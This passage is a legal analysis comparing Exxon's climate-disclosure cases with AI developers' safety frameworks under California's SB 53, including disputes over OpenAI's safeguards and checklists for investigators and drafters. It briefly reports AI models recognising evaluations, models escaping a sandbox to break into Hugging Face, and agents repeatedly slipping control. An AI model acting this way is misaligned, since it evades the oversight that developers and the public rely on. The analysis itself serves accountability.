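The last claim is the easiest to attack under *Omnicare*, because the developer bases its opinion on its tests and leaves out a known reason to distrust them. Not checking for suspicion might have been reasonable a few years ago. Now that Anthropic and the UK institute have published findings on the problem, another developer will struggle to argue that nobody could have known. Its models may be less suspicious than Anthropic's, but it needs some evidence to say so.

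A caveat also has to be where readers will connect it with the result. If a developer puts the good figure in its announcement and the warning on page 140 of a technical report, it could cite a Second Circuit decision that ExxonMobil used in its brief, which held that a disclosure isn't deceptive merely because the company could have improved it. Ostrager took a similar view when he conceded that Exxon's key paragraph "could have been written in bold type". That defence is fair if the warning was clear and reasonably easy to find, but weaker if the developer says in the announcement that the test settles the question, because most readers will never reach the warning.

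### Whether liability makes developers say less

Critics of SB 53 have worried that its ban on misleading statements gives AI companies a reason to keep quiet about catastrophic risk, since a company that never mentions the risk can't mislead anyone about it. They worry particularly about interviews and blog posts, where companies have no duty to discuss it. An executive who admits on a podcast that the safety team is worried about a model gains little, and a future plaintiff could quote the admission.

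Exxon's experience supports the worry. Its lawyers pointed out that no law required it to use carbon prices, and that most American companies did not disclose theirs. The state sued over two reports that Exxon published at its shareholders' request. A competitor that had refused such a request would have had no report to be sued over. Ordinary securities law often favours silence in this way. In the UBS case, the Second Circuit repeated that "disclosure is not a rite of confession", and held that companies have no duty to reveal wrongdoing that nobody has charged or proved.

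The AI statutes change this for the subjects they cover, because they make it illegal for a large developer not to publish its framework or risk summaries. A ban on misleading statements is also more useful when companies have to publish, because without the ban they could meet that duty with reassuring falsehoods.

The exemption reduces the danger for interviews and blog posts but doesn't remove it. A researcher who says, "I think there is a one in ten chance this technology goes badly wrong," is giving an honest opinion and has little to fear from the state if that opinion has some reasonable basis. A company's lawyers may still advise against saying it, because proving good faith takes time and money and the remark could turn up in a shareholder's lawsuit. The ban is probably still worthwhile, because the public would lose more if developers could publish false test results without penalty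 than if researchers followed that advice.

Liability may do more harm by discouraging developers from checking whether their models recognise tests. The release report must summarise the assessments a developer conducted under its framework. If the framework doesn't call for this check and the developer never runs it, there is no awkward result to summarise. The reasonableness requirement counters this only after someone has sued and persuaded a judge that a careful developer would have checked. New York's AI office could act sooner by using its rulemaking power to require developers to report, alongside each safety result, whether they checked for evaluation awareness and what they found.

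Anthropic made its disclosure about Claude Sonnet 4.5 before SB 53's ban took effect in January 2026, so the disclosure is little evidence of how the ban affects what companies publish. The ban does give developers a reason to be candid about their tests, because a good result is much easier to defend if they publish its main weakness with it.

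## Other cases over safety and risk statements

The judgment for Exxon was one judge's decision on one set of facts. Plaintiffs in similar cases have often done better, at least early on. Most of their successes came in defeating a motion to dismiss, in which a company argues that the lawsuit would fail even if its allegations were true. The judge has to assume that they are true, so a plaintiff who survives the motion hasn't proved anything yet. Later, either side can ask for summary judgment, which a judge grants if the evidence leaves no real factual dispute for a trial.

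| Case | What the company told people | Contrary fact | How far the case got |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ramirez v. Exxon Mobil*, carbon claims | It used a proxy cost of carbon in its planning | It allegedly used a lower cost or none | Survived a motion to dismiss; excluded from the class action |
| *Ramirez*, asset claims | Its Canadian and Rocky Mountain assets were sound | It had allegedly hidden losses | Jury verdict for Exxon |
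| *Massachusetts v. Exxon Mobil* | Various assurances about climate risk and its fuels | It allegedly knew of greater dangers | Survived a motion to dismiss; undecided in May 2026 |
| *In re BP* | Its new safety system covered its operations | The system allegedly did not cover rigs owned by contractors | Survived in part; no class action on these claims |
| *In re BHP Billiton* | It put safety first and managed its risks | It had allegedly received warnings about a dam | Survived in part; settled |
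| *SEC v. SolarWinds* | It controlled passwords and access to its systems | Staff had allegedly reported widespread failures | Survived in part; the SEC dropped it before trial |
| *United Paperworkers v. International Paper* | It handled environmental matters appropriately | It had a record of environmental offences | Judgment for the shareholder, upheld on appeal |

### The same allegations in Texas

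Shareholders sued Exxon in federal court in Dallas in November 2016, two years before New York did. A Pennsylvania carpenters' pension fund took over as lead plaintiff and claimed that Exxon had misled investors about its carbon costs, losses at the Kearl oil-sands operation in Alberta, and the value of its gas fields in the Rocky Mountains. The fund took most of its evidence on carbon costs from a court filing New York had made in June 2017, so the two cases relied largely on the same evidence.

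Judge Ed Kinkeade let nearly all of the claims proceed in August 2018. According to The D&O Diary's *Dismissal Motion Denied ExxonMobil Climate Change Related Securities Suit* (2018), he thought a reasonable investor "would likely find it significant" that Exxon had applied a lower proxy cost than it disclosed. He accepted that if Exxon had left its carbon cost out of the calculation, its opinion that the gas fields had kept their value could be misleading. The plaintiffs also had to allege scienter, and Kinkeade found a plausible motive in Exxon's wish to keep its AAA credit rating before a $12 billion bond sale.

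Judge Kinkeade's view of the carbon claims depended on Exxon having a single proxy cost, with one value in public and a lower one in private. New York's lawyers gave up that idea at the start of their trial. By 2023 Kinkeade described the proxy cost as a figure for how climate policies would affect world energy demand, which is close to what Exxon had argued all along. Exxon had asked him to reconsider his 2018 ruling because of its victory in New York, but he refused in March 2022 without giving reasons, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Ramirez v. Exxon Mobil Corp*.

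The carbon claims failed at the next stage, when the fund asked to sue on behalf of everyone who had bought Exxon shares over almost three years. Hardly any of those people could show that they had read a report about carbon. *Basic v. Levinson*, the Supreme Court case about secret merger talks, lets shareholders sue without that proof. In an efficient market, the share price reflects public statements, so a court presumes that anyone who bought at that price relied on them. The company can defeat the presumption by showing that its statements didn't affect the price. Each shareholder would then have to prove reliance individually, which makes a class action impractical.

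Exxon's expert was again Allen Ferrell. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023), Kinkeade examined seven dates on which the truth had supposedly emerged. Ferrell searched 480 analysts' reports and found only six that commented on New York's investigation, and none of the six analysts had changed a target price because of it. None of the reports commented on California's investigation. Exxon's shares fell significantly on the day the Los Angeles Times reported that investigation, but the fall was not significant when measured only up to the market's opening. Ostrager had accepted the full day as the standard measure. Kinkeade thought that if the shorter measure was ever suitable, it was for a brief article published hours before trading began, and he ruled for Exxon on that date too.

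The fund's one strong date was October 28, 2016, when Exxon announced that it might have to remove about 3.6 billion barrels of oil sands from its proved reserves, and its shares fell significantly. The fund argued that Exxon would have had to do this sooner if it had used its published carbon cost. Kinkeade rejected the argument because the announcement had nothing to do with carbon costs, and the fund had no evidence that investors had connected the two. The argument was also weak because companies calculate their proved reserves from past prices and current costs, so a carbon price that Exxon expected in 2030 would have had little bearing on the calculation.

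Kinkeade allowed a class action over the Canadian and Rocky Mountain assets but not over carbon costs. He pointed out that New York's June 2017 filing, which set out the evidence about the internal costs, had caused no statistically significant fall in the share price on either measure. He did not find that Exxon's statements about carbon had been accurate, and in theory a shareholder could still have sued individually over them.

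The remaining claims went to trial in late April 2026, with roughly $3 billion at stake. After three weeks, the jury found for Exxon on every count. Tom Melsheimer, one of Exxon's lawyers, said the plaintiffs had no emails or other documents showing an intent to defraud (Shrake, *Dallas Jury Clears ExxonMobil in Securities Fraud Case*, 2026). The jury's written answers suggest that the case failed before intent mattered. Bloomberg Law's *ExxonMobil Wins at Securities Trial Over Downturn Accounting* (2026) reports that the jury decided the investors had not proved any misrepresentation about the value and profitability of the assets.

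No jury has considered whether a reasonable investor would have cared about Exxon's lower carbon cost. The D&O Diary's *Rare Securities Suit Trial Results in Defense Verdict in ExxonMobil Case* (2026) counts about 30 trials among more than 7,000 securities class actions filed since 1996. Because trials are so rare, a ruling like Kinkeade's in 2018 is often the most a court says about a claim, and readers can easily mistake it for a finding.

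### Claims on behalf of consumers

Massachusetts sued Exxon in October 2019, while the New York trial was under way. It sued under chapter 93A, the state's consumer-protection law, which treats a statement as deceptive if it could reasonably lead people to act differently than they otherwise would. A brief by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office divides the case into three claims: that Exxon deceived investors about the risks to its business, deceived consumers about its products, and misled consumers with green advertising. The two consumer claims don't depend on whether investors cared about a carbon price in 2040, so the state can instead ask whether a driver would have bought different fuel, or less of it.

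All three claims survived Exxon's motion to dismiss in June 2021. Exxon had also invoked a state law that protects people from lawsuits meant to silence them, but Judge Karen Green found that it had not shown the suit had that purpose (Insurance Journal, 2021). In May 2022, the state's highest court held that the law does not apply at all to civil enforcement by the Attorney General (Insurance Journal, 2022).

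More than four years later, the case is still about procedure as much as deception. In April 2026 the two sides were disputing a protective order, which usually limits what a party must hand over or who may see it, according to the docket in the Climate Litigation Database's *Commonwealth v. Exxon Mobil Corp*. Exxon has also sued Massachusetts for allegedly mishandling its request for public records about the state's own compliance with climate law. Bloomberg Law's *Exxon, Massachusetts Clash Over Climate Damages, Public Records* (2026) describes both disputes as continuing in May.

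Connecticut has a similar consumer case, which has also survived a motion to dismiss. Exxon argued that some of its advertisements only stated opinions. The judge declined to separate fact from opinion on the complaint alone, especially since the state alleged that Exxon's internal research contradicted its advertising, according to 43(B)log's *thorough opinion allows CT's greenwashing claims against Exxon to proceed* (2025). In Connecticut, whether a statement is fact or opinion depends partly on whether it can be checked objectively. Neither state has yet had to prove what Exxon knew or what its customers understood.

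### Safety systems that failed in public

After an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, BP introduced a company-wide safety system called the Operating Management System, which it described to investors as a single framework for its operations. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. BP had hired the rig from a contractor, Transocean, and shareholders alleged that BP's safety system did not apply to contractor-owned rigs.

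A federal judge in Houston dismissed many of the shareholders' claims about BP's general commitment to safety but let some about its safety system proceed. Nobody can prove that a company wasn't committed to safety, but it is possible to check whether its safety system covered a particular rig. An investor might also reasonably have assumed that an offshore driller's safety system covered the rigs that drilled its wells.

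The explosion made the alleged gap visible, but it also made the damages harder to calculate. Suppose that BP's description of its system concealed an increase in the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and that a disaster would cost shareholders $30 a share. (All of these numbers are invented.) Someone who bought a share and held it for a year would have overpaid by:

(0.002 − 0.001) × $30 = $0.03

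When the disaster happens, that person loses $30. The shareholders wanted to recover the larger sum, arguing that they would not have bought at all had they known the true risk. In 2015 the federal appeals court for Texas refused to let them do so as a class, because some investors would have bought despite the higher risk. BP later paid $175 million to settle a separate class action, but that case covered investors who bought after the explosion and concerned BP's statements about how much oil was leaking. The settlement is therefore not a success for the claims about the safety system.

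The case against the mining company BHP Billiton followed a similar disaster, the collapse of a dam holding back mining waste in Brazil in November 2015, which killed 19 people. BHP owned half of the company that ran the dam. Shareholders alleged that BHP had received warnings about the dam while assuring investors about its safety and risk management. A federal judge in New York dismissed some of their claims in 2017 and let others continue, and BHP settled the next year for $50 million without admitting liability. The amount a company pays to settle may reflect the cost of defending itself and the embarrassment of having its emails made public, as well as the chance of losing at trial.

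### SolarWinds and its security statement

*SEC v. SolarWinds* comes closest to a dispute over an AI safety framework, because it concerned a technical document on a company's website. SolarWinds sells software for monitoring computer networks. In 2020 it emerged that hackers working for a foreign government had hidden malicious code in its Orion product and used it to get into customers' systems.

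SolarWinds had published a Security Statement telling customers how it protected its own systems. In it, the company described a password policy and said it gave employees only the access they needed for their jobs. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Tim Brown, in October 2023. The SEC quoted internal presentations and messages in which staff complained of weak passwords and too many people with administrator rights.

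In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds, including the claims about its risk warnings to investors, its announcements after the attack and its accounting controls. He also found its press releases and blog posts about security too general to sue over. But he let the SEC proceed with its fraud claims over the Security Statement's account of passwords and access. SolarWinds had written the document for customers, but investors could read it too, and he thought investors would care about basic security at a company that sold software to protected networks. This is probably the most important part of the ruling for AI developers, who could similarly argue that they wrote a framework for engineers and officials rather than investors.

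The SEC's position got worse after the two sides exchanged evidence. When SolarWinds asked for summary judgment in April 2025, its lawyers wrote that the SEC "now admits that SolarWinds routinely implemented each of the challenged policies", according to MLex's *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack* (2025). The lawyers were referring to a list of undisputed facts that both sides had signed. The SEC had originally claimed that the company routinely failed to follow those policies.

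This is the defence's description of the admission, and "routinely" allows for exceptions. If 30 of a company's 1,000 user accounts broke its password rules, the company would still be following its policy routinely, but a statement that every account follows the policy would be false. The SEC opposed summary judgment, so it evidently thought it still had a case. But it had accused SolarWinds of pervasive failure, and 30 bad accounts in 1,000 would not have been pervasive.

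The SEC's witness, a former employee who called himself a whistleblower, also did badly. He had worked in marketing, not security. In *Litigators of the (Past) Week* (Todd, 2025), SolarWinds' lawyer Sean Berkowitz recalls showing the witness one document after another that he hadn't known about. Berkowitz then asked whether he lacked the information to support his allegations. "This is becoming very apparent, yes," the witness answered.

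The parties told the court in July 2025 that they had settled, and in November the SEC permanently dropped the case. SolarWinds and Brown paid nothing and gave up any claim to recover their legal costs from the government.

The SEC's reason for dropping the case is unclear. Its *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) cites only the history of the case and the agency's discretion, and adds that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Berkowitz's colleague Serrin Turner believes that the agency could no longer reconcile its accusations with the facts it had conceded. Freshfields' *SEC seeks dismissal of cybersecurity disclosure case against SolarWinds* points instead to a new enforcement director, Margaret Ryan, who took over around the time the settlement was due and signed the dismissal personally, which is highly unusual. It adds that the agency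 was still planning to go to trial earlier in the same administration.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The parties had announced their settlement before the terms were due, so the change of director doesn't easily explain why the SEC wanted to settle, but it might explain why a settlement that could have included a penalty became a complete withdrawal. The case also had weaknesses unrelated to passwords. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* notes that SolarWinds published the statement nearly a year before it sold shares to the public, and that Brown didn't write it.

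Turner complained that the SEC had built its case by searching the daily messages of technical staff and treating their discussions of risk as confessions. The SEC would say that those messages show whether a company follows its own policies. But security staff are paid to look for faults, so a good security team may well write more alarming messages than a bad one. The same is true of people who test AI models for dangerous behaviour. New York had a milder version of this problem with the emails of Exxon's planners.

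### Actions over AI products

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a frontier developer's safety framework, or its statements about catastrophic risk, misled anyone. Regulators have acted against more ordinary AI safety claims. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (roughly, how often the software makes a serious factual error) of less than 1 in 100,000. The state alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, paid no penalty and agreed to explain how it calculates such figures.

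Two months later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, settled with Evolv, which sells AI-based weapons scanners to schools. Evolv had claimed that its scanners detected weapons while ignoring harmless objects. According to the FTC, a student carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed a classmate with it. The settlement gave some schools the right to cancel their contracts.

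Neither company went to trial, so nobody had to prove materiality. It would have been easy to prove, since a hospital buys medical software partly for its accuracy and a school buys a weapons scanner to find weapons. The safety claims were about what the customer was buying, but a developer's claims about biological-weapons tests seldom are.

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit the harm to children. The FTC did not accuse them of wrongdoing. Families have also sued OpenAI over deaths they blame on ChatGPT, but those lawsuits mainly concern the product's design.

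### What the stronger claims have in common

Most of the claims that judges allowed to proceed over the company's objection concerned a specific process the company said it was already using, such as BP's safety system or SolarWinds' password rules. The closest equivalent in Exxon's reports was the sentence about all significant projects, which New York treated as secondary to the $80 figure.

The plaintiffs also alleged that the process had failed widely. A judge can dismiss one weak password as a mistake, but not a company that hardly enforces its password policy. Widespread failure has also been the hardest part to prove. The SEC alleged it in its complaint but, according to SolarWinds, could not support it after discovery. New York's expert had similar trouble because nearly all the Exxon models he adjusted were for Alberta.

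In most of these cases, a disaster had already happened. An explosion or a hack gives investigators a reason to look and makes it much harder for the company to argue that nobody cared about its safety measures. But it doesn't prove that the company's statement was false, since a determined government can hack even a company with good passwords. The dispute over Exxon's carbon costs involved no such event. The shareholders in Texas tried to use the October 2016 fall in Exxon's share price as one, but failed because the fall had another cause.

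### A judgment for the shareholder

International Paper lost its case, although the statement at issue was vague and no disaster had shown it to be misleading. In 1992 its shareholders voted on whether the company should adopt the Valdez Principles, a set of environmental commitments. Ceres, which would write to Exxon about stranded assets in 2013, had drafted the principles after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. The board urged shareholders to vote no, saying the company had already dealt with environmental matters in an appropriate and timely way.

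A union that owned shares in International Paper sued the company. The year before, International Paper had pleaded guilty to federal crimes over hazardous waste at a mill in Maine, and regulators had accused it of many other violations. The company argued that shareholders could have learned all this from newspapers and its annual filing with the SEC. In 1993 the Second Circuit held that scattered news reports, and a filing the company hadn't sent to voting shareholders, did not correct what the board had told them.

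"Appropriate and timely" is no more specific than many of the phrases that later courts have dismissed as puffery, and a judge might well dismiss it today. But International Paper had used the phrase to answer a specific question, whether it needed new environmental rules. Shareholders who were told that the company had the matter under control, but not told about the guilty plea, were missing the most relevant fact. Exxon's 2014 reports also answered a question from shareholders, but there was no shareholder vote for a court to set aside.

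The union had several advantages that New York lacked. The facts that contradicted the company's statements were convictions and official complaints, so the union did not need hostile witnesses to explain internal emails. The federal rules on shareholder votes do not require proof of intent to deceive. The union also sought only a new vote, which the court ordered.

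## An AI developer's safety framework put through the same steps

The first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 came in February 2026, less than six weeks after the law took effect. As in the Exxon case, most of the argument was about what a few published words meant.

### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the level at which a model could make large-scale cyberattacks much easier. OpenAI had no definite proof that the model was that capable but couldn't rule it out.

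The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, said that a High rating obliged OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment, in case the model itself deceives its developer or sabotages its work. The group claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, which it calls long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

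The disputed rule is in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One column lists the risks of High cyber capability, including the risk that a model could get past the company's own controls. OpenAI wrote that this risk arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. In the next column, which lists the safeguards, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use of the model inside the company, but does not mention autonomy.

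OpenAI addressed the gap in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model. The company wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that every High cyber model needed the safeguards. It said the "intended meaning" was that the safeguards applied only when the model also had long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this clearer in future versions.

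### The best argument for each side

OpenAI's best argument is that its framework matches safeguards to risks. Its stated method is to work out how a risk could arise and then choose protections against it. The risk here is a model that escapes its controls, which, according to the table, requires both autonomy and hacking skill. A model without autonomy would therefore not pose the risk that the safeguards are meant to prevent. The safeguards are also labeled "guidelines" in their column heading.

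The Midas Project can answer that the entry begins with the word "Require" and has only one condition, large-scale internal use. OpenAI wrote a second condition in the column beside it, so it clearly could have written one here. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI's listed response to long-range autonomy itself is to require a misalignment report for any model with High capability in a tracked category. If the cybersecurity entry also applied only to autonomous models, it would add little to that rule. OpenAI could reply that it called the responses in that list "potential", so only the cybersecurity entry is a firm requirement.

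An appendix to the framework helps both sides. It lists several ways for OpenAI to show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough, including testing that shows the model can't act autonomously. This suggests that OpenAI saw a lack of autonomy as something to prove during the safeguards review, not as a reason to skip the review. But the appendix also gives OpenAI a second defence. The company could accept the Midas Project's reading and argue that it had met the requirement by showing that the model lacked autonomy.

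That defence depends on evidence that OpenAI admits is thin. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. Its spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the conclusion. But OpenAI also wrote in the card that the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out the danger, but for autonomy it treated a lack of evidence as good enough. A judge would want to know why OpenAI applied a stricter standard to cybersecurity.

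There is less doubt about what OpenAI did. It was monitoring its staff's use of Codex but acknowledged that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use, because it reviewed the model's actions only afterwards. The state would still have to show that internal use was "large-scale". Apart from that, the case would depend almost entirely on what the table meant.

### How the dispute compares with Exxon's "where appropriate"

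Exxon had put its condition in the sentence itself, so its lawyers could defend the literal text. OpenAI needs a court to apply a condition in one column of its table to the text in another. Its position is closer to that of New York, which wanted Ostrager to apply the $80 figure in one sentence to the next. He refused, and a judge who read OpenAI's table the same way would probably side with the Midas Project. But Ostrager also gave weight to what Exxon's witnesses said they had meant, and OpenAI's drafters could give similar testimony.

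*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, posted on the forum LessWrong before the dispute began, gives some evidence of how an outsider read the table. It lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability when a company uses the model widely in-house, but adds "probably". A reader with no stake in the dispute therefore leaned towards the Midas Project's reading, though the reader's uncertainty also supports OpenAI's claim that the wording was ambiguous.

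Unlike Exxon, OpenAI published its interpretation when it released the model. Anyone who read the note knew which safeguards OpenAI thought were required, so a claim that it misled the public about its compliance would be weak. The note is also evidence of good faith. It helps less against a claim that OpenAI breached its framework, because the state wouldn't have to prove that anyone was misled. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, complained that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

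An investigator would be interested in the words "recently realized." If drafts from early 2025 show that OpenAI always meant to include the autonomy condition, it has a good case. If nobody mentioned the condition until the cybersecurity results came in, the episode would resemble Exxon's in Alberta, where the company dropped its standard carbon cost after planners saw how it affected their forecasts.

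The state would also have to establish which document SB 53 made binding in February. OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework before the law existed. On May 28, it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which it says is its framework under the California law. If a document other than the Preparedness Framework had that status in February, the state would need to find the promise there or treat the Preparedness Framework as an ordinary public statement. If OpenAI had published no framework for SB 53 by then, that alone would have been a violation.

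Assuming the Preparedness Framework was the binding document, the Midas Project has the better reading of the table. But a judge who thinks both readings are reasonable may hesitate to fine a company for choosing one of them. The claim for breach seems to have about an even chance of success, and a claim for a false statement would probably fail.

### What California has done since

In February, the California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and it appears to have taken no public action over GPT-5.3-Codex by early December. It did act over a July incident in which newer OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software.

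Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, argued that the models in the break-in clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). The break-in can't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February, but it suggests a better claim about the later models. Even on OpenAI's own reading of the table, a model with High cyber capability and long-range autonomy needs the safeguards if the company uses it widely inside. But this claim is harder to make because by July OpenAI had named the other document as its SB 53 framework.

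California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on September 29, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53's duty to report incidents did not cover the break-in, which had killed or injured nobody.

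Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. He says the company actually missed signs that its AI agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Like the surviving claims against BP, this claim concerns a specific process the company said it already had, and it follows a visible failure. Bonta also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If he can prove that, OpenAI will struggle to argue that the July attack was an isolated mistake.

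Bonta sued only seven weeks after the September subpoena. By his own account, OpenAI had handed over little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages. New York investigated Exxon for three years and obtained millions of pages before suing. Bonta has also accused OpenAI of "knowingly" developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which invites the same dispute over employees' honesty that hurt New York's case.

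### A second accusation from the Midas Project

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of ignoring its newer framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published neither a risk tier nor an assessment of the risk of losing control for any major model released since May, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and pointed to the assessments it had published under the Preparedness Framework.

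OpenAI could defend a missing risk tier in almost the same words Exxon used, because it wrote in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable". A missing tier therefore proves little. But in the same section OpenAI wrote unconditionally that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. It also wrote that it records the results of its risk assessments in the report that SB 53 requires for each model.

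California could use those two sentences the way New York might have used "all significant proposed projects". If OpenAI never made the estimate, it probably breached its framework. If it made one and left it out of the report, the state could argue that the report was incomplete. This accusation is stronger than the one in February because it doesn't depend on how a table is read.

### An invented case with eight models

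The following example is invented. A large AI developer with shares listed in New York publishes a framework containing the sentence "We test every frontier model for help with biological weapons before release." The developer releases eight models in 2027, after the RAISE Act has taken effect.

The developer's records show that it tested five of the models in the form the public received. For the other three, it tested an earlier version, trained the model further and released it without retesting it. In its year-end report, the developer lists a test score for each of the eight models and writes that it followed its framework for every release.

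The test has 200 questions. The developer's internal rules require extra safeguards for any model that scores 40 percent or more. After the state sues, an expert runs the test on the three released versions.

| Model | Training after the original test | Published score | Score of the released version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2 | Two days, to fix formatting | 31% | 31% |
| Model 5 | Five weeks, on computer code | 29% | 33% |
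| Model 7 | Six weeks, including biology papers | 32% | 44% |

An ordinary reader would take "every frontier model" to mean the models the developer releases. The developer would argue that a model is still the same model after some extra training. That argument would be stronger if the developer had published a rule on this, as OpenAI did. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model adapted from one that fell below the High threshold ordinarily needs no further safety measures, unless there is reason to think it has become much more capable.

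Testing an earlier version is not improper in itself. Two outside groups tested a "near-final, representative version" of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI also had people attack one of its safeguards while the safeguard was running with older models. OpenAI disclosed both facts in the system card and, unlike the invented developer, warned that newer versions could change some of the results.

The logs make the developer's practice easier to prove than Exxon's was, because they record which version the developer tested and when. But a court would also have to decide whether two versions are equivalent, which the judge in Exxon never had to consider. Model 2 got the same score both times. Model 5 scored four points higher the second time, which could easily be chance on a test of this length. Model 7 scored 12 points higher, which is much less likely to be chance, and the increase took it over the developer's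 own limit.

An AI model is a file, so an expert can later run the original test on exactly what the public received, whereas Boukouzis, in the Exxon case, had to alter spreadsheets he didn't fully understand. But a good result on a later test doesn't prove that the developer kept its promise to test before release, because it didn't know when it released Model 2 that the score would stay the same. The developer's better argument is that two days of formatting work didn't create a new model.

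**Failure to comply with the framework.** The state needs only the promise and the logs. It doesn't have to find an investor or anyone else who cared about the tests, so the lack of such witnesses, which Ostrager kept mentioning, would not matter. Believable testimony from employees would also matter less, since the good-faith exemption doesn't cover a breach. The state should win on Model 7 and probably on Model 5, since five weeks is a lot of training. Either side could win on Model 2.

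The developer's claim that it followed its framework for every release is false if it breached the framework even once. The state also has to prove that the error was material, which would be difficult if Model 2 were the only problem. Model 7 makes this easier to prove, because an official who knew the true score would have asked what extra safeguards the developer had added.

The developer's best defence is that the person who wrote the report relied in good faith on a spreadsheet with "biology test complete" beside all eight models. A judge might well believe that, as Ostrager believed Exxon's staff. But relying on the spreadsheet was probably unreasonable, because it didn't show which version the developer had tested. The state would probably win, though less easily than on the breach.

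Under the Martin Act, good faith would be no defence, but the state would have to show that a reasonable investor would have cared about the missing tests. Three late tests might not matter to someone valuing the whole company. The state's chances would improve if Model 7 earned a large share of revenue and the developer had to withdraw it to add safeguards. Without facts like these, the state would probably lose on materiality, as New York did against Exxon.

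### The same case with "where appropriate"

Suppose the framework instead reads, "We test frontier models for help with biological weapons before release where appropriate." All the other facts stay the same, and the state's chances become roughly these:

| Claim | "Every frontier model" | "Where appropriate" |
|---|---|---|
| The developer breached its framework | Probably wins on Models 5 and 7 | Probably loses, unless nobody decided whether to retest |
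| It falsely claimed to have followed the framework | Probably wins | Probably loses |
| It published a misleading score for Model 7 | Probably wins | Probably wins |
| It misled investors under the Martin Act | Probably loses | Probably loses |

The developer can now say that it judged the earlier tests enough. If its head of biology testing wrote before each release that the changes were too small to justify another test, the claim for breach would probably fail, even if the judgment about Model 7 was poor. If nobody considered the question, the state could argue that "where appropriate" promised at least a decision, but that case is much harder to make than one based on a missing test.

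The looser wording also puts the developer at risk, because the state could argue that "where appropriate" alone is less detailed than New York requires.

The new wording does not help the developer defend the score it published for Model 7. The developer told the public that the model had scored 32 percent, but the version it released scores 44 percent. The state should base its main claim on the published score because it describes the model's danger, not the developer's compliance with the framework.

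### A checklist for an investigator

1. Write down what the sentence promises, and to whom, before opening any internal files.
2. Establish which document the law made binding on the day of each release, and keep a dated copy.
3. Start with the versions the public received, and match each one to a test date and a release date.
4. Ask the company to preserve those exact versions so that an expert can rerun the tests.
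5. If the company says its wording was ambiguous, ask for the drafts and for the first message in which anyone noticed the problem.
6. Find out who approved each departure from the framework, and whether they already knew the test results.
7. Look for published scores and other specific claims that are false on any reading of the framework.
8. Get sworn evidence from outside witnesses before promising a judge that they will testify.

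### A checklist for a developer drafting a statement

1. Put every condition in the same sentence as the promise it limits.
2. Explain how much further training makes a new test necessary.
3. If the words "where appropriate" are unavoidable, publish the criteria and record each decision before the release.
4. Ask the testers which version they tested before writing that the company followed its framework.
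5. Publish the exceptions. "We tested five models in final form and three in an earlier version" is a much safer sentence than "We followed our framework."
6. If a promise no longer fits, change the framework and publish the new version before releasing a model that would break the old one.
7. If the company has more than one safety document, state clearly which one the law requires it to follow.
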